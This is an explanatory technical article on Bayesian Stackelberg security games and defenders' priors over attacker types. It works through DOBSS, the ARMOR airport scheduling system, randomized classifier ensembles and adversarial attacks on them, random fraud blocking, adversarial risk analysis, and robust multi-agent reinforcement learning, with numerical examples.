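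The same reasoning works for larger tables. For each follower action, the leader finds its best mixed strategy among those that make the follower choose that action, then keeps the best of these strategies. Each search is a *linear program*, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, traces the method to a 2006 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm.

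### A thief and a saboteur

As before, the guard covers target A with probability c and otherwise covers target B. The guard loses 10 if an attack hits A unguarded and 4 if it hits B unguarded. This time, every attacker can choose either target.

A saboteur wants to do as much damage as possible. The best patrol against a saboteur is c = 5/7, with an expected loss of 2.86, as in the earlier game.

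Suppose the attacker is a thief, A holds archives that are precious to their owner but worth only 2 to the thief, and B holds cash worth 6 to the thief. The thief expects 2(1 − c) from A and 6c from B, and so attacks B whenever c is at least 1/4. The guard should spend a quarter of the time at A, just enough for the thief to choose B, and the rest at B. The expected loss is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

| Patrol | Loss from the saboteur | Loss from the thief |
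|---|---|---|
| c = 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| c = 1/4 | 7.5 | 1 |

Knowing that the attacker is a thief cuts the loss by almost two-thirds. But the patrol that is best against thieves does very badly against saboteurs, so the guard needs to know how common each type is. If a share p of attackers are thieves, the expected loss for any c between 1/4 and 5/7 is

$$4pc + 10(1-p)(1-c)$$

The expected loss is lowest at c = 1/4 if p is above 5/7, and at c = 5/7 if p is below 5/7. Values of c outside the range from 1/4 to 5/7 are never better. If 80% of attackers are thieves, the guard should choose c = 1/4, and the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 2.3.

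The union objective can't represent this difference, because the thief and the saboteur have the same set of possible actions. Preparing for the most damaging action in that set leads to c = 5/7 even if 99% of attackers are thieves. For the image classifier, the thief's counterpart is an attacker who gains only when the model labels a cat a dog, while the defender cares more about other mistakes.

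Separate payoffs can also represent deterrence. If attackers lose something when the guard catches them and get a payoff of 0 for staying home, a good enough patrol may deter some types from attacking at all.

### Turning several types into one follower

In general, follower type l has prior probability p_l and its own pair of payoff tables. When the leader plays i and a follower of type l plays j, the leader gets R^l_ij and the follower gets C^l_ij.

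The *Harsanyi transformation*, named after the economist John Harsanyi, turns this into an ordinary game with a single follower. This follower chooses a plan that specifies what each type would do, and both players' payoffs are averages over the types, weighted by the prior. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains the transformation with an example of two types that have two actions each, which gives four plans.

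The thief and the saboteur also have four plans between them. This table has a row for each plan and shows the guard's average loss when 80% of attackers are thieves.

| Thief attacks, saboteur attacks | Guard at A | Guard at B | Patrols that lead to this plan | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 10 | c up to 1/4 | 7.5 |
| A, B | 0.8 | 8 | none | – |
| B, A | 3.2 | 2 | c from 1/4 to 5/7 | 2.3 |
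| B, B | 4 | 0 | c of 5/7 or more | 2.86 |

For example, if the thief attacks B and the saboteur attacks A, a guard at A loses 4 to the thief and nothing to the saboteur, which averages 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The guard can now apply the method for a single follower by solving one linear program per plan. The third plan gives the lowest loss, 2.3, at c = 1/4. No patrol leads to the second plan, because the thief attacks A only if c is at most 1/4 and the saboteur attacks B only if c is at least 5/7.

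The number of plans is a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of types. The usual payoff table has one column per plan, so K types with n actions each produce n^K columns. Four types with eight actions each produce 4,096 columns, and ten types with five actions each produce 9,765,625.

### DOBSS

Paruchuri and colleagues avoid the large table with DOBSS, the Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. It puts the leader's choice and every type's response into one optimization problem:

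$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,q,\,a}\quad & \sum_l p_l \sum_i \sum_j R^l_{ij}\, x_i\, q^l_j\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_i = 1,\quad x_i \ge 0\\
& \sum_j q^l_j = 1,\quad q^l_j \in \{0,1\}\quad \text{for every type } l\\
& 0 \;\le\; a^l - \sum_i C^l_{ij}\,x_i \;\le\; (1-q^l_j)\,M\quad \text{for every } l \text{ and } j
\end{aligned}$$

The variable x_i is the probability that the leader plays action i. The variable q^l_j is 1 if type l responds with action j and 0 otherwise, and a^l is type l's payoff from its response. The objective is the leader's expected payoff, weighted by the prior.

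The last line makes each type choose an action that maximizes its own payoff. The left inequality requires a^l to be at least the payoff from every action. For the action that the type takes, q^l_j is 1, so the right side is 0 and a^l must equal that action's payoff, which is therefore the highest. For the other actions, the right side is M, a constant large enough that the right inequality has no effect.

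Suppose the guard chooses c = 1/2. The thief then expects 1 from A and 3 from B. Assigning A to the thief would require a to be at most 1 by the right inequality and at least 3 by the left inequality for B, so only B is feasible. An M of 10 is large enough in this game because the expected payoffs of each attacker's two options never differ by more than 10.

The objective multiplies x_i by q^l_j, so it isn't linear. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, z^l_ij, which equals x_i if type l responds with j and 0 otherwise. Extra constraints make the leader's strategy the same against every type. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers), which standard software can solve.

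Handling each type separately doesn't make the answer any worse. In the transformed game, the follower's payoff from a plan is

$$\sum_l p_l \sum_i C^l_{i\,j_l}\,x_i$$

where j_l is the action that the plan gives to type l. Each term depends on only one type's action, so the best plan consists of each type's own best response. The saboteur's choice makes no difference to what the thief should do. Paruchuri and colleagues prove from this that the decomposed problem and the transformed game have the same optimal value, and that a solution to either gives a solution to the other.

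With four types and eight actions each, DOBSS has 32 yes-or-no variables in place of 4,096 columns. Those variables can still combine in 4,096 ways, but the software can usually rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one. In tests on randomly generated burglary games with three houses, DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 10 seconds, while solving a linear program for every plan took more than 30 minutes with more than seven types.

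### Computational hardness

For a single follower type, the linear programs find the best commitment in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. With several types, the problem is NP-hard, a result that Letchford and colleagues also credit to Conitzer and Sandholm. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

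Good approximations are also hard to compute. A leader whose payoffs are never negative can earn, on average, at least 1/K of the best possible payoff by picking one of the K types at random and committing to the best strategy against that type alone. Letchford and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better fraction unless P = NP, even if followers have only two actions.

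The problem is even harder if the leader drops the prior and prepares for the worst type. It is then NP-hard even to distinguish games where the leader can secure a payoff of 1 against every type from games where some type will always hold the leader to 0.

The computation is difficult because the followers have separate aims. If every type wants only to minimize the leader's payoff, the leader's payoff against type l is the smallest of the sums Σ_i R^l_ij x_i over the actions j. The leader can then use one linear program to maximize either the prior-weighted average or the worst type's value. This is the zero-sum case covered by the minimax theorem. Assuming the worst about attackers' aims therefore makes the defense easier to compute, but that defense may suit the actual attackers less well.

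### Solving games with many types

These hardness results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better on ordinary games. *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) introduced HBGS, which first solves smaller games that contain only some of the attacker types. It uses their solutions to rule out responses a type will never make and to set an upper limit on the leader's payoff for each remaining response. HBGS can then skip any combination of responses whose limit is below the best payoff found so far.

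Removing a few responses early saves a lot of work. Five types with ten actions each give 100,000 plans, but ruling out two actions per type leaves 32,768. For six types with 30 actions each, HBGS took an average of 231 seconds, while DOBSS took 12,594. HBGS also solved games with 50 types and five actions each in about 55 minutes.

*A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) presents HUNTER, which gets tighter bounds from a simplified version of the whole game. The paper's example has one guard, two targets and two attacker types, a common one with prior probability 84% and a rarer one with 16%. Both types have the same available actions and affect the guard in the same way. The only difference is that the rarer type gains 1 from hitting target 2 when it is unguarded, while the common type gains nothing.

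1. HUNTER solves an easier problem in which a type may respond separately to the parts of a blended strategy. This gives an upper limit of 0.560 on the guard's payoff, with the guard covering target 1 two-thirds of the time. Against real responses, that strategy earns 0.506.
2. It then supposes that the rarer type attacks target 1. The upper limit falls to 0.5, which is below 0.506, so HUNTER discards this possibility.
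3. If the rarer type attacks target 2, the upper limit is 0.506. The guard already has a strategy that earns this much, so the search is over.

The simplified problem overestimates what the guard earns because it treats covering target 1 two-thirds of the time as a mix of covering both targets equally (with weight 2/3) and always covering target 1 (with weight 1/3). Against the rarer type, the guard would earn 0.5 by covering both targets equally and −1 by always covering target 1, so the mix averages 0. But the rarer type responds to the overall strategy by attacking target 2, and the guard earns −1/3.

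On games with 50 types and five actions each, HUNTER took an average of 17.7 seconds, while HBGS and DOBSS did not finish within an hour. With 200 types, there are 5²⁰⁰ possible complete plans, and HUNTER took 19 minutes and examined about 5,300 partial or complete plans.

### Types drawn from a continuous range

A defender may know roughly what attackers want but not be able to put exact numbers on it. For example, the thief might value the cash at anything between 4 and 8, which gives infinitely many types. The usual solution is to sample a finite number of values from the range and treat each one as a type with equal prior probability.

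Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe tested this in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* on small games with five targets and one guard. Their exact solver could handle at most seven sampled attacker types. Methods that used thousands of samples but only approximated the best patrol did clearly better. The most successful one starts with no coverage and repeatedly adds a little wherever it helps the defender most. It found the best strategy in over 90% of the games.

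The simplest approach, replacing each uncertain payoff with its average, was often worse than covering every target equally. The thief game suggests why. The best patrol against a thief who values the cash at 6 is c = 1/4, which leaves the thief indifferent between the cash and the archives. If the thief values the cash at 5.5 instead, the archives become the better target and the guard's loss rises from 1 to 7.5. Sampling a range of values reveals this risk, and the guard can reduce it by spending a little more time at A.

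Sampling can also account for mistakes in carrying out the patrol or in the attacker's observation of it. Yin and Tambe used 30 random games to compare HUNTER, with 100 samples, against two methods designed to be robust to such errors. HUNTER had the highest average payoff in all 30. The comparison favors HUNTER because HUNTER optimizes the average payoff, while RECON, one of the other methods, maximizes the worst-case payoff. HUNTER was also given the correct distribution of errors, which a real defender would have to estimate.

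### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The best-known use of DOBSS is ARMOR, a scheduling system for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. The police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and anyone planning an attack could study a fixed schedule. In August 2007, ARMOR began scheduling checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November it began scheduling patrols with dogs in the terminals.

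In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe attacker types that differ in capability, planning constraints and money, such as smugglers, criminals and terrorists. The exact number of types is secret, but Pita and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the police wanted at least four. In the largest game, the police could deploy the dogs in 784 ways, and each attacker type had eight actions. DOBSS solved this game with four types in about 80 seconds.

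The payoffs for a checkpoint depend on the chance of catching the attacker, the damage an attacker using that road would cause and the attacker's capability. Heavy traffic makes it harder to catch an attacker, so the system takes traffic volume as an input. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker may benefit from publicity even after an arrest. Attackers can also choose not to attack.

According to Kiekintveld and colleagues, the numbers in such models come from available data and expert opinion, and data on terrorists is often limited or imprecise. The basis for the prior is even less clear. Pita and colleagues give the example of a 20% chance of a well-financed, determined attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur, but they don't derive these figures from data.

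DOBSS computes probabilities, and ARMOR draws a schedule from them. Suppose the police can place two checkpoints at three locations, A, B and C, and C matters much less than the others. ARMOR might choose A and B 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint when they have specific intelligence. If they override a choice that the calculation strongly favors, the system warns them, because frequent changes would undo the optimization.

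The published evaluation compares ARMOR with a uniform schedule, which picks every option with equal probability. With one checkpoint and two attacker types with probabilities of 10% and 90%, the expected payoff to the police was −1.72 under ARMOR and −2.112 under the uniform schedule. For the dog patrols on a Friday, the expected payoff was 1.37 with three units scheduled by ARMOR and −1.47 with six units scheduled uniformly.

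These figures come from the same payoff model that DOBSS optimizes. With equal resources, DOBSS could not have scored worse, so the comparisons mainly show how much the weighting matters if the model is right. The baseline also differs from the airport's earlier practice. The police had alternated checkpoints, opening one on one day and closing it the next, which is easier to predict than choosing uniformly at random.

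In another test, the probabilities for placing two checkpoints barely changed as the prior for one of two attacker types varied from 10% to 90%. By contrast, the patrol for the thief and the saboteur switches abruptly at a prior of 5/7.

Evidence from the airport itself is more limited. The police gave very positive feedback and spent less time writing schedules. Officers made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. As Pita and colleagues acknowledge, this was not a controlled experiment, so it's unclear whether the schedule led to the arrests.

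## Classifiers built for a mixed population of users and attackers

ARMOR picks checkpoint schedules at random so that attackers can't plan around them. *MTDeep* (2017) applies the same idea to image classification, picking a neural network at random for each image, and its prior covers legitimate users as well as attackers. Later systems block at random, simulate the attacker's decision, or estimate which type of attacker is present, instead of choosing among networks.

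### Three networks and two types of user

In MTDeep, the defender has three networks that classify MNIST digits: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron and a hierarchical recurrent network. Their architectures differ, so a change that fools one may not fool the others. A share α of users are attackers, and the rest submit unaltered images. The attacker can choose among three attacks, each made against one of the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step.

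Let x_i be the probability of using network i, A_i its accuracy on unaltered pictures and R_ij its accuracy under attack j. The defender chooses the probabilities that maximize

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i x_i A_i \;+\; \alpha\,\min_j \sum_i x_i R_{ij}$$

This is a small Bayesian Stackelberg game, which DOBSS can solve. If everyone is an attacker (α = 1), the best mix on MNIST uses the three networks with probabilities 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665. Weighting the accuracies in the payoff table by these probabilities gives about 29% under each of the three attacks, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them.

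| Defense | Accuracy under the worst listed attack |
|---|---|
| Best single network | 11.6% |
| Three networks, equal probabilities | 24.5% |
| Three networks, best probabilities | 29.2% |

Most of the gain comes from mixing the networks, and choosing the probabilities well adds less than five points. But *MTDeep* warns that mixing with equal probabilities can be worse than using a single network if one of the networks is very weak.

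If nobody is an attacker (α = 0), only accuracy on unaltered pictures matters, and the defender uses the CNN every time. The defender may switch to mixing networks at quite a low α. Under attack, the best mix beats any single network by at least 17.6 points. If that mix lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1 point, it is better than the CNN alone once attackers make up about 5.4% of users.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) sets up a similar game for a defender who knows only an upper limit on the share of attacked inputs. The attacker can mix between several attacks and leaving the input unchanged.

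### Attacks on the whole mixture

MTDeep's main limit is that its attacker can respond to the probabilities only by picking one of three ready-made attacks, each designed for a single network. An attacker who knows all three networks could look for a change to the input that works against the mixture.

A random mixture of classifiers can be much less accurate under attacks on the whole mixture than under attacks on its individual members. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) examines three CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy under attacks made against either of the others but fell to 0% under attacks made against itself. If each network is chosen with equal probability, a payoff table of these three attacks gives an expected accuracy of about (87% + 87% + 0%) / 3 =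 58%. Projected gradient descent on the mixture's average loss reduced accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC, an attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed for random mixtures, reduced it to 14.9%.

Attacking the average loss can fail because a full step along its gradient may fool none of the classifiers, even when a step in another direction would fool one. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, (0.9, 0.9), and the attacker can move it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1. One classifier is correct when the first number is positive, and the other is correct when the second number is positive. If the classifiers are chosen with equal probability, the gradient of the average loss points diagonally, and a full step leads to about (0.19, 0.19), where both are still correct. A full step along the first axis leads to (−0.1, 0.9), which fools the first classifier and halves the expected accuracy. ARC goes through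 the classifiers in turn, computes a change intended to fool each one, and keeps the change if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested pairs of networks in which the second was trained on attacks against the first. For ℓ∞ noise on CIFAR-10, one such pair had 61.1% accuracy under the average-loss attack but 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone had 45.7%. Results were similar for five architectures and four datasets, and the best policy under ARC was always to use only the first network.

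This is consistent with the theory in favor of randomizing. The best mixture can't be worse than the best single network, because always using one network also counts as a mixture. But a defender who tests the mixture with a weak attack may choose the wrong probabilities.

One remedy is to put stronger attacks in the payoff table. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) do this for a range of CIFAR-10 defenses in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*. On average, only 21.6% of the altered images made for one defense also fooled another. They therefore added attacks that combine the gradients of several defenses, and let the defender use voting as well as random selection. The game is zero-sum and finite, so a linear program solves it. They report robustness gains of 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.65% on Tiny ImageNet over every individual defense they tested.

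These attacks are a clear improvement on MTDeep's list, but they still add up gradients from different models, so they may sometimes miss changes, as the average-loss attack does. All of them use ℓ∞ noise, so the game covers different attack methods but only one perturbation set.

### Blocking inputs at random

MTDeep's attacker wants to cause any mistake, but a fraudster or spammer has a more specific aim, which the defender may not know. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) considers a defender who must separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones. The defender has a prior over attacker types with different payoffs and is penalized for every false alarm.

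A bank that handles payments of €100, €200 and €500 illustrates the solution. A thief gains the value of a payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. To hold the thief's expected gain to €100, the bank can let all €100 payments through but has to block half of all €200 payments and 80% of all €500 payments.

The same reasoning works for any list of types. Let R_i(v) be what type i gains if input v gets through, and let G_i be the most the defender will let that type gain on average. If a blocked attacker gets nothing, the defender should block v with probability

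$$\pi(v) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_i\Big[1-\frac{G_i}{R_i(v)}\Big]\Big)$$

A lower probability would let some type exceed its limit, and a higher one would add false alarms without tightening any limit. The defender therefore only has to choose one limit per type.

Suppose 1% of payments come from thieves and every legitimate payment that the bank blocks costs €5. Among legitimate payments, 80% are for €100, 15% for €200 and 5% for €500.

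| Rule | Thief's best expected gain | Legitimate payments blocked | Expected loss per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | €500 | 0% | €5.00 |
| Block every €500 payment | €200 | 5% | €2.25 |
| Block every €200 and €500 payment | €100 | 20% | €1.99 |
| Block at random, with a limit of €100 | €100 | 11.5% | €1.57 |

Random blocking limits the thief to the same €100 as the strictest rule in the table, with far fewer false alarms. With these numbers, no other limit gives a lower loss. The bank can block randomly by drawing a threshold for each payment. It blocks payments of €200 or more 50% of the time, only €500 payments 30% of the time, and nothing 20% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) proved for an earlier version of the game that a defender loses nothing by using only threshold classifiers.

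A second type of attacker resells goods and gains €300 from a €200 payment. To hold this type's expected gain to €100, the bank must block two-thirds of all €200 payments, including those from legitimate customers. If resellers are rare under the prior, the bank may do better to allow them a higher gain.

Despite the different payoffs, this problem avoids the computational difficulty of general Bayesian Stackelberg games. The defender loses whatever an attacker gains, and the defender's loss from false alarms doesn't depend on the attackers' choices. The game is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the defender solves a max-min problem, maximizing its payoff given that each type of attacker chooses the attack that reduces that payoff most.

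This makes the search much smaller. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible inputs and 2 to the power of a million ways to label them, but with two attacker types the defender has to choose only two numbers. Roussillon and Loiseau also give a training method that provably comes close to the best classifier, and a method for learning during use, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

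Their attackers respond fully to the classifier, so within the model they are stronger than MTDeep's. But the evidence comes from simulations, and the defender must still know what each listed type of attacker would gain from every input. A fraudster whose payoffs are not on the list may find a profitable payment that the thresholds let through.

Such a game can also model benign users as an attacker type with nothing to gain. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) does this for control systems, where false alarms do harm even when no attacker is present. It assumes that the attacker knows the defender's loss function and the exact prior.

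### Simulating the attacker's choice

Game theorists call that kind of assumption *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, knows that the other side knows them, and so on. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider it unrealistic in many applications. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead treats the attacker's payoffs and beliefs as uncertain and simulates what the attacker would do.

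*Adversarial classification* (2018) introduced the approach for classifiers, and Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended it to more than two classes and to more kinds of model. Their method for detecting malware works as follows:

1. Draw a possible attacker at random, including what each mistake by the classifier is worth to it and how it expects the classifier to respond.
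2. Take a file from the distribution of unaltered files and find the change this attacker would make. Benign files stay as they are.
3. Keep the original file if the simulated result matches the file that has actually arrived, or comes close to it.
4. Repeat, then average the classifier's predictions over the originals it has kept.

Suppose half of all files are malware, and a suspicious instruction appears in 90% of malware but only 10% of benign files. A file arrives without the instruction. A classifier that ignores attackers gives a 10% probability of malware. But suppose the simulation suggests that attackers hide the instruction in 60% of the malware that contains it. Out of 1,000 files, 320 malicious and 450 benign ones would then arrive without it:

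$$\text{malware: } 50 + 0.6\times 450 = 320 \qquad\quad \text{benign: } 450$$

The probability of malware is therefore 320/770, or about 42%. The missing instruction is still evidence that the file is harmless, but much weaker evidence than before.

Gallego and colleagues tested this on real programs described by 76 yes-or-no features. The classifier had to distinguish trojans, adware, viruses and benign files, and was 68% accurate without attacks. When the attacker could change one feature of each malicious file, accuracy fell to 52%. Simulating the attacker raised it to 66%. A simpler defense, which treated every file one change away from the observed one as equally likely to be the original, left accuracy at 52%.

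The recovery is impressive, but the test favored the method in two ways. The defender's uncertainty about the attacker was centered on the attacker's true payoffs and beliefs, so the prior was almost right. Gallego and colleagues also describe the attacker as a worst case, but it didn't respond to the finished defense. It assumed that the classifier would average its predictions equally over files one change away, as the simpler defense does, so the attack was aimed at that defense rather than the one that did best.

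The method is also too slow for images, because hardly any simulated image would match the one received. Gallego and colleagues therefore simulate attacks during training, adding random noise to the steps of a gradient attack and varying the step size and the number of steps. On MNIST, this made a small network substantially more robust to FGSM and projected gradient descent. In both experiments, the prior covers uncertainty about a single attacker. Gallego and colleagues leave populations with several attackers to future work.

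### The attack as a random channel

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) covers both versions. It describes an attack by p(x′|x), the probability that an original picture x arrives as x′. Communication theory calls this a *channel*. A reactive defense works backward from x′ to the likely originals, as the malware classifier does. A proactive defense trains the model on pictures sampled from the channel.

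Adversarial training and *randomized smoothing*, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, are limiting cases of the framework. A channel related to the one Gallego and colleagues use on MNIST makes the connection easier to see. It draws each allowed change δ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)}$$

where β controls how well the attacker aims. Suppose there are three allowed changes, with losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0. At β = 0, all are equally likely and the average loss is 1.07, as under random noise. At β = 1, the average is 1.57. As β grows, the channel concentrates on the worst change and the average approaches 2.0, the loss that adversarial training uses.

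A channel can also represent a prior over several attacker types. If type k occurs with probability π_k and always makes the worst change in its own set, the average loss over the channel equals the prior-weighted objective. A defender who doubts that real attackers always find the worst change can give each type a lower β.

Whether the attacker responds to the defense depends on the channel. In the example, the probabilities change whenever the model's weights change, unless β is zero. A channel of fixed noise does not depend on the model. In the framework's experiments, proactive training that models uncertainty about the attack did better on both accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities. The reactive version still takes a lot of computation. A defense that does well on average over a channel is not guaranteed to work against an attacker who always picks the worst change.

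### Inferring the type first

So far, the prior has been the same for every input. But an attacked picture may contain evidence of its attacker's type, which a defender can use to choose a specialist classifier. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) built PROTECTOR on this idea in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*. A first classifier predicts the type of perturbation in a picture, and a second one, trained against that type, predicts the label.

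PROTECTOR's theoretical argument has two parts. The first is that, on a simple artificial task, different types of perturbation produce different distributions of inputs, so a classifier can tell them apart. The second is that misleading this classifier may make it harder for the attacker to fool the network that handles the input next. For example, an ℓ∞ attacker gains a lot if the input goes to the ℓ1 specialist, but the perturbation has to look like an ℓ1 attack to the first classifier and still fool a specialist trained against ℓ1 attacks.

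Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility theorem still applies to PROTECTOR, because it covers every classifier, including two-stage ones. PROTECTOR can help only where the attacks leave different traces, such as the black edges on rotated CIFAR-10 images.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defenses based on adversarial training, the family that includes MSD, by more than 5% against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Maini and colleagues also report large gains when spatial and recoloring attacks are included. These results are encouraging, given how small the differences between recent training methods are, but they depend heavily on the attack used. A gradient attack on one specialist ignores the first stage, and a hard choice between specialists gives the attacker no useful gradient, so a fair test has to attack both stages together. The trade-off makes such an attack harder to carry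 out, but the argument for it doesn't quantify how much accuracy would remain under a better attack.

Zhang and Wang take the threat to the first stage more seriously in their own design. Their system has routers at several layers of the network, each choosing among experts. Zhang and Wang point out that an attacker who controls the routing can send each picture to the expert least able to handle it. An ℓ1 attacker who could always route pictures to an ℓ∞ specialist would make the other experts irrelevant. They therefore use only experts with a minimum level of robustness under every norm. This makes the experts less specialized but reduces the loss when the router makes a mistake.

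*Divided We Fall* (2025) also combines experts through a learned gate. Its evaluation gives the attacker full knowledge of the model but covers only ℓ∞ noise, so it doesn't test whether a gate can handle several types of attack.

None of these image defenses requires the defender to specify how common each attack is. But the first stage still learns from some mixture of examples, and if most of them contain ℓ∞ noise, it may tend to label doubtful cases as ℓ∞ noise.

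### A continuum of saboteurs

A defender has only one chance to infer the type from a single picture, but can accumulate evidence over a longer interaction. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) studies teams of AI agents that have learned to cooperate, in which an attacker may take over one member. The other agents don't know which member it is or what the attacker wants. The attacker's aim can be anything from mild interference to complete sabotage, so there are infinitely many types.

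Kazari and Dán group the types by the damage they do to a fixed reference team. If the team's expected reward is V_max without an attacker, V_min under the worst sabotage and V under the attack in question, the attack's severity is

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

Suppose the team scores 100 normally and 20 under the worst sabotage. An attack that reduces the score to 70 has a severity of 30/80, or 0.375. If the severity scale is divided into four equal levels, this attack belongs to level 2.

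The BATPAL method trains one attacker per level to do as much damage to the current team as that level allows. The team trains against all of them, with a uniform prior over the possible types, including the case of no attacker. Each agent also has a network that estimates from past observations which agents have been compromised and how severely, and the agent's actions depend on this belief.

The levels reduce the cost of preparing for the worst. Kazari and Dán prove that a defense built for level k out of K falls short of the best possible response by at most

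$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

In the example, the limit is 20 points at level 1 and 80 at level 4, while a single worst-case defense has a limit of 80 for every attack. The proof assumes that the defender already knows the level and the compromised agent and can observe the full state of the environment, whereas BATPAL has to estimate the level and the agent as it runs.

The experiments used ten attackers in each of four environments. Four of the ten attackers were BATPAL's own training opponents, three came from the training of rival defenses, and three were new to every method. The results below are win rates in a StarCraft II battle with five agents.

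| Defense | No attack | Average over the three new attacks | Worst of the ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 98% | 65% | 38% |
| EIR-MAPPO | 96% | 39% | 7% |
| RAP | 94% | 38% | 8% |
| Gen-Maxmin | 98% | 30% | 0% |
| No defense | 96% | 16% | 0% |
| Separate defense trained for each attack | 100% | 83% | 64% |

BATPAL's lead is large, and using it reduces performance very little when no attacker is present. RAP and Gen-Maxmin each did better than BATPAL against the attacker from their own training. The last row shows how much the team could gain by knowing the attacker in advance.

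These attacks are fairly strong because the attacker controls every action of the compromised agent and has learned how to use it. BATPAL's training opponents also adapted to the team as it learned. The three new attackers trained while the other agents' behavior stayed fixed, and the attackers taken from rival defenses had adapted to those defenses instead.

Without the belief network, BATPAL's win rate against one of the new attackers fell from 72% to 33%. It was still only 34% when the agents were given the attacker's true type during training instead of an estimate. Kazari and Dán suggest this is because the type records how severe an attack is but not how the attacker behaves, so two attackers at the same level may need different responses. Training against four fixed attackers instead of the severity levels gave a win rate of 42%, although those four also differed in severity.

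## What happens when the prior is wrong

Neither BATPAL's uniform prior nor the 20–80 split in the ARMOR example comes from a count of real attackers. A wrong prior does harm only if it leads the defender to choose a different defense than the right prior would. The defender therefore needs to know at which priors the best defense changes, and how much worse the wrong defense performs there.

### The best model for each prior

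The CIFAR-10 networks that Maini and colleagues trained in 2020 are a convenient example because they share an architecture and were tested against the same attacks. Newer networks would have different boundaries, so the numbers below only illustrate the calculation.

Suppose every user is an attacker. A share p of them use ℓ∞ noise and the rest use ℓ1 attacks. The expected accuracies follow from the results table given earlier:

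$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AVG:}\quad & 42.5\,p + 54.0\,(1-p) = 54.0 - 11.5\,p\\
\text{MSD:}\quad & 48.0\,p + 53.0\,(1-p) = 53.0 - 5.0\,p\\
\text{ℓ∞ only:}\quad & 50.7\,p + 16.0\,(1-p) = 16.0 + 34.7\,p
\end{aligned}$$

AVG is best if p is below about 15%, MSD is best if p is between about 15% and 93%, and the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks is best if p is above about 93%.

| Share using ℓ∞ noise | AVG | MSD | ℓ∞ only |
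|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 48.3% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 95% | 43.1% | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| 100% | 42.5% | 48.0% | 50.7% |

A defender who believes that 95% of attackers use ℓ∞ noise should choose the specialist, which scores 0.7 points higher than MSD at that share. If the true share is 50%, that choice loses 17 points. MSD is within 2.7 points of the best network at every share. The 15% boundary also depends on a one-point difference between AVG and MSD under ℓ1 attacks, which is smaller than the sampling error with 1,000 test images. MSD is the safer choice for a defender with any real doubt about p.

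Choosing a network is harder when some users are benign. Let α be the share of users who attack, and suppose that attackers are equally likely to use ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. The network trained only on ℓ2 attacks becomes a serious candidate because its clean accuracy is 90.2%. Its expected accuracy is 90.2 − 44.7α, compared with 84.6 − 30.8α for AVG and 81.1 − 26.0α for MSD. If attackers can instead pick the worst attack for each picture, union accuracy replaces the average over attacks, and the values of α at which the best network changes shift considerably.

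| | ℓ2-trained network is best | AVG is best | MSD is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attacker has one method, all equally common | below 40% attackers | 40% to 73% | above 73% |
| Attackers pick the worst attack for each picture | below 30% attackers | 30% to 35% | above 35% |

So if half of all users are attackers, the defender should choose AVG in one case and MSD in the other. The prior has to be right about both the number of attackers and what each of them can do.

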